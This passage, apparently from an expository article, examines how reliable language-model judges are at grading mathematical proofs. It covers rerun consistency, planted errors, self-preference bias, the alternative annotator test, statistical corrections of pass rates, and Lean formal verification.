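as the number of problems grows. Here σₛ² is the variance between systems, and σₛⱼ² is the variance due to judges' leanings towards particular systems. If a judge likes one solver's style, more problems only measure that liking more precisely. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 for a judge drawn from a panel of nine and 0.798 for one drawn from the six current models in that panel. A better protocol helped. In another comparison, Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, a ten-point scale and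 reference answers, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The figures for proofs may be quite different, but the limit applies to any benchmark that relies on one judge.

### Grading the same proof again

Agreement between repeated runs doesn't show whether a judge is slightly inconsistent on every proof or very inconsistent on some of them. Before Naik and colleagues improved its prompts, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict in three runs on 76.8% of the proofs in ProofBench. A judge would match that figure if it had about an 8% chance of giving its less common verdict on any proof, or if it always gave the same verdict on 69% of the proofs and was equally likely to give either verdict on the remaining 31%. Running the judge ten times on each proof would show which description is closer, and in the second case organisers would know which proofs to send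 to an expert. All the judges in the study became more consistent when they reasoned for longer.

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for example by passing every proof. The test setup can also hide variation. Gonzalez and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A proof that a judge would otherwise pass in six runs out of ten may then pass every time. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the models at first answered 99.8% of the repeated requests with stored copies of earlier replies. The judges would have seemed perfectly consistent if Anand hadn't compared the replies' identification numbers.

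### Changing the wording

A grade shouldn't change if someone renames the variables, swaps the order of two independent lemmas or rephrases an argument. To test this, researchers give the judge both versions and count the changed verdicts. They then have to subtract the changes that occur when the judge grades the same text twice. If 8% of verdicts change on regrading and 11% change after a rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

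In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), a language model restates a theorem and its proof, either freely or as a numbered list of steps. The researchers used these restatements to test programs that translate proofs into formal language, but a judge could also grade them. Someone would have to check them first, because the model may repair a flawed proof while restating it. This method would show whether a judge rewards a particular style, but it wouldn't catch a judge that misses the same error in every version.

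The judge's instructions can also vary. Naik and colleagues found two prompts that led to opposite verdicts on 51% of the proofs. One told the judge to pretend not to know much mathematics and to demand a justification for every nontrivial claim, and the other told it to look for false lemmas. This shows how much of a judge's strictness comes from the person who writes the prompt, but not that judges are sensitive to wording alone, because the prompts set different standards. When a judge compares two answers instead of grading one, their order shouldn't affect the verdict, but Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

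### Planted errors

Researchers can test directly for missed errors by putting an error into a correct proof and checking whether the grade falls. In the proof that groups of order *p*² are abelian, changing "cyclic" to "abelian" in the last two sentences would introduce such an error. Ospanov and colleagues created their olympiad proofs by choosing a target score and then damaging the parts of the official solution that were worth the points to be deducted.

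The intended score isn't always the right one. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors automatically, with repeated rounds of criticism and revision, and asked experts to grade 50 of the results. The experts' grades matched the intended score exactly in 67% of cases and came within one point in 83%. In the other 17%, a judge that graded correctly would seem to be off by two points or more. Errors planted by a model may also be easier to spot than natural ones. On the USAMO 2025 problems, the weighted kappa between judges and reference scores averaged 0.07 higher for the model's errors than for errors planted by people.

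A good test includes correct proofs, since a judge can catch every error by rejecting everything. Naik and colleagues used 140 incorrect proofs in which another model had identified the errors, although they checked only 15 of that model's notes. With the strictest prompt, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 108 of the proofs. Across 12 prompts, it found the right error at least once in 137, but no single prompt found nearly that many. Some of these prompts also made it reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

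Attempted proofs of false theorems can be used to check graders without anyone having to plant errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, in which solvers try to prove claims that recent papers have refuted, as a test of whether they admit that they cannot. Any complete proof of such a claim must contain an error, so nobody has to find the error to know that the proof is wrong. Organisers could also give these proofs to a model judge, or mix a few into a human grader's pile, to measure how often each catches errors of this kind. However, proofs of false theorems may contain more blatant mistakes than failed proofs of true ones.

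### Favouring one's own model family

A model judge that scores its own solutions higher than other solvers' may be biased, or its solutions may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with reliable outside judgments of the same answers. Because a judge may score all work too high, the average excess on other solvers' work can then be subtracted from the excess on its own. For example, if a judge scores its own proofs 0.5 points above the expert on average and other solvers' proofs 0.3 points above, the additional excess for its own work is 0.2 points.

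*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. A harmful preference for their own wrong answers persisted, especially on tasks the judges themselves did badly. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it. This suggests a reason for similar bias in grading proofs, since a model that accepts a false lemma when it writes a proof will probably accept it again when it grades one.

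Evidence on whether model judges favour their own mathematical work is mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that ProofGrader, which runs on o3, was more than one point off the expert score for 28.9% of o3's solutions, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two solvers. ProofGrader was therefore less accurate on o3's work, but these figures don't show whether it scored that work too high or too low. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that o3 correctly judged 81% of its own proofs and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Gemini did about equally well on both (91% of its own, 89% of o3's). *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) found no sign of favouritism when models rated translations of mathematics into formal language. For example, a small Qwen model consistently scored GPT-4.1's translations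 above those of another Qwen model.

A model judge's bias toward its own answers can extend to answers from related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to overrate models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never scored their own answers, so the study measures only preference for related models. It also records how predictable each answer is to each judge, to see whether familiarity explains the preference. Hiding the solver's name isn't enough to prevent this favouritism, so a panel of judges from several families is safer.

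### The alternative annotator test

A judge doesn't have to match the experts perfectly to be useful, since experts don't match each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether the judge agrees with a group of human graders at least as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three graders and 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps:

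1. Leave out one human grader. For each proof, calculate how well the judge's grade agrees with the remaining humans' grades, and how well the left-out human's grade does.
2. Find the share of proofs on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out human (ρ_f), and the share on which the human does at least as well as the judge (ρ_h). Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired *t*-test to decide whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The tolerance ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
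4. Repeat this for every grader, and adjust the results for having run several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the graders.

The outcome can depend heavily on ε. Suppose that on 100 proofs the judge does better than the left-out human on 10, worse on 18 and equally well on 72. Then ρ_f is 0.82 and ρ_h is 0.90. The test statistic is

t = (0.08 − ε) / 0.053

where 0.053 is the standard error of the difference. With ε = 0.2, the value that Calderon and colleagues use for experts, *t* is −2.3 and the judge wins. With ε = 0.1, their value for crowd workers, *t* is −0.4 and it loses. If all three graders gave the same result, the judge would beat all of them or none, depending only on the tolerance. With ε = 0.2 but only 50 proofs in the same proportions, it would beat none.

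With a tolerance of 0.2, a judge that is useless for proofs can pass the test. Suppose 170 of 200 proofs are correct and 30 are wrong, and three experts agree on all of them. A judge that marks every proof correct ties with each expert on the correct proofs and loses on the wrong ones. The difference is 0.15, *t* is about −2.0, and the judge passes the test even after the adjustment for multiple tests. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for data in which one grade is much more common than the others, and proof benchmarks would often need it. The test also assumes that the experts as a group are right, so a judge that finds an error all three missed will lose to each of them on that proof.

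Nagl and colleagues adapted the test to German law exams, using three blind reviews per solution. Two model judges from different companies passed the test on human-written solutions. Few proof benchmarks collect that many grades per solution, and even in the June round of First Proof, different people refereed each problem.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people grade every item, which suits benchmarks whose experts grade only in their own fields. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, each with at least three human grades, replaces one grade per item with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%, so if the humans' chance-corrected agreement is 0.80, agreement must stay above 0.78 with the judge included. The judge that passed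 everything in the example above would fail, because the humans agreed perfectly and the test therefore allows no added disagreement. On 20 datasets from various fields, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 trials, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

Even a judge that makes many mistakes can give a good estimate of a solver's pass rate if its error rates are known. Let *t* be the share of a solver's proofs that an expert would pass, *f* the judge's leniency rate and *h* its harshness rate. By the same reasoning as for AdvancedMathBench's judge, the observed pass rate is

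observed = *t*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *t*)*f* = *f* + *t*(1 − *f* − *h*)

and therefore

*t* = (observed − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *h*)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. It requires the judge to pass good proofs more often than bad ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

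On QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro had a leniency rate of 0.38 and a harshness rate of about 0.087, so the denominator is 1 − 0.38 − 0.087 = 0.533. A solver with an observed pass rate of 85% would have a true rate of (0.85 − 0.38) / 0.533, or about 88%. A solver with an observed rate of 70% would have a true rate of (0.70 − 0.38) / 0.533, or about 60%, so the gap between the two would grow from 15 points to 28.

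The division also enlarges random error. With 272 problems, an observed rate of 85% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which becomes 4.1 after the correction. Uncertainty about *f* and *h* adds more error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that account for this uncertainty and a method for deciding how many correct and incorrect answers the experts should label. The formula can also give impossible results, such as 107% for an observed 95%, if the error rates don't apply to the solver.

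The correction's main weakness is that it uses the same error rates for every solver. Suppose solver A writes fluent proofs, and the judge's leniency and harshness rates are 50% and 5% for A but 26% and 12% for solver B. If A has truly solved 70% of the problems and B 75%, the judge will pass about 81.5% of A's proofs and 72.5% of B's. Correcting with the QEDBench rates changes these scores to 82% and 65%, which widens the worse solver's lead from 9 points to 17.

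Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates differed between solvers on MMLU-Pro, a test of university subjects. On biology questions, one judge's value of 1 − *f* − *h* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In such cases, applying the same correction to both models can favour the wrong one with high confidence, as happened in one of the comparisons. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each solver, which takes a lot of expert time for proofs. Estimating a leniency rate near 38% to within 10 points requires about 90 bad proofs. If 70% of a solver's proofs are good, experts have to grade about 300 to find that many, which would take around 220 hours per solver at QEDBench's pace.

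### Combining a few expert grades with many judge grades

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the need for separate error rates. Experts grade a random sample of one solver's proofs, and the judge grades that sample as well as the solver's remaining proofs. The estimate, in the form that Fiedler gives, is

estimate = expert rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

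Suppose an expert passes 70 of 100 sampled proofs, and the judge passes 80 of the same 100 and 81.5% of the remaining proofs. The judge's results suggest that the sample was 1.5 points harder than the rest. Adding this difference to the expert's pass rate (λ = 1) gives an estimate of 71.5%, while leaving it out (λ = 0) keeps the estimate at 70%. PPI++, a refinement of the method, chooses the λ that gives the smallest random error. The judge's 10-point leniency cancels out because it affects both of the judge's pass rates. If the judge is more or less lenient towards another solver, that doesn't bias the other solver's estimate, because each solver has its own sample.

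The number of expert grades saved depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. With a very large number of judge-graded proofs and the best λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The published rates for GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench imply a correlation of about 0.57, so 100 expert grades would give the same precision as nearly 150 without the judge. With a correlation of 0.9, they would match more than 500. At 0.57, the method makes expert grading somewhat more efficient but does not replace it.

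It also usually requires a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions assume earlier results don't influence what people grade next. Organisers who send experts only the doubtful proofs would need one of the newer versions that allow for this.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank models on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, with known labels for 5% of the answers. The ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the true ranking, but the 95% interval ran from 0.49 to 0.91. Like every method that starts from expert grades, the method also reproduces the experts' mistakes and strictness.

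### What a Lean proof settles

If the proof assistant Lean accepts a formal proof that adds no axioms and leaves no step unproved, nobody has to check its inferences for errors.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem states the original problem. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 2 − 5 is 0. The statement that *a* = *b* whenever *a* − *b* = 0 is therefore true for integers but false for Lean's natural numbers, and a solver given the natural-number version would lose credit for failing to prove a false statement. If the formal theorem has contradictory assumptions, a solver could earn credit without solving the original problem, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

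If the benchmark supplies the formal statement, an expert can check it once for all solvers. But if solvers write in English and a program translates their proofs, every translation needs checking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* uses a language model to compare both the formal statement and the formal proof with the originals, and the model's judgments then need checking too. The proof needs checking as well as the statement because a translator may fill a gap that the solver left, making the Lean proof correct even though the written one wasn't.

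Partial credit also needs judgement. Lean accepts a proof with one lemma marked as unproved and issues a warning, but a grader has to decide whether that lemma is a routine detail or the main difficulty of the problem. The referees in First Proof had to decide this for the unproved claim about valuated matroids. Lean also doesn't check exposition or attribution, so a formal version of ProofCouncil's proof about Möbius bands would pass whether or not it cited Schwartz.

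Written proofs are cheap to judge. At the prices Grayzel paid in May 2026, even a panel that calls GPT-OSS-120B 12 times would cost about two cents per proof. Dekoninck and colleagues report in their account of the evaluation platform MathArena that systems that write formal proofs can cost more than $50 per problem. That price is for finding and formalising a proof, so it is closer to a solver's cost than to a judge's.

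Formal benchmarks now include research mathematics, such as the problems MathArena's ArXivLean takes from recent papers. ArXivLean has 140 problems, 53 of them in current use, compared with 387 in the platform's final-answer benchmark and 415 in BrokenArXiv. None of the three needs an expert to grade each solution, and none involves grading written proofs of true theorems. Lean checks the formal proofs in ArXivLean. In BrokenArXiv, a judge only has to recognise whether a solver claims to have proved a false statement. Another judge compares answers in the final-answer benchmark, and did so correctly for 99.65% of past responses.
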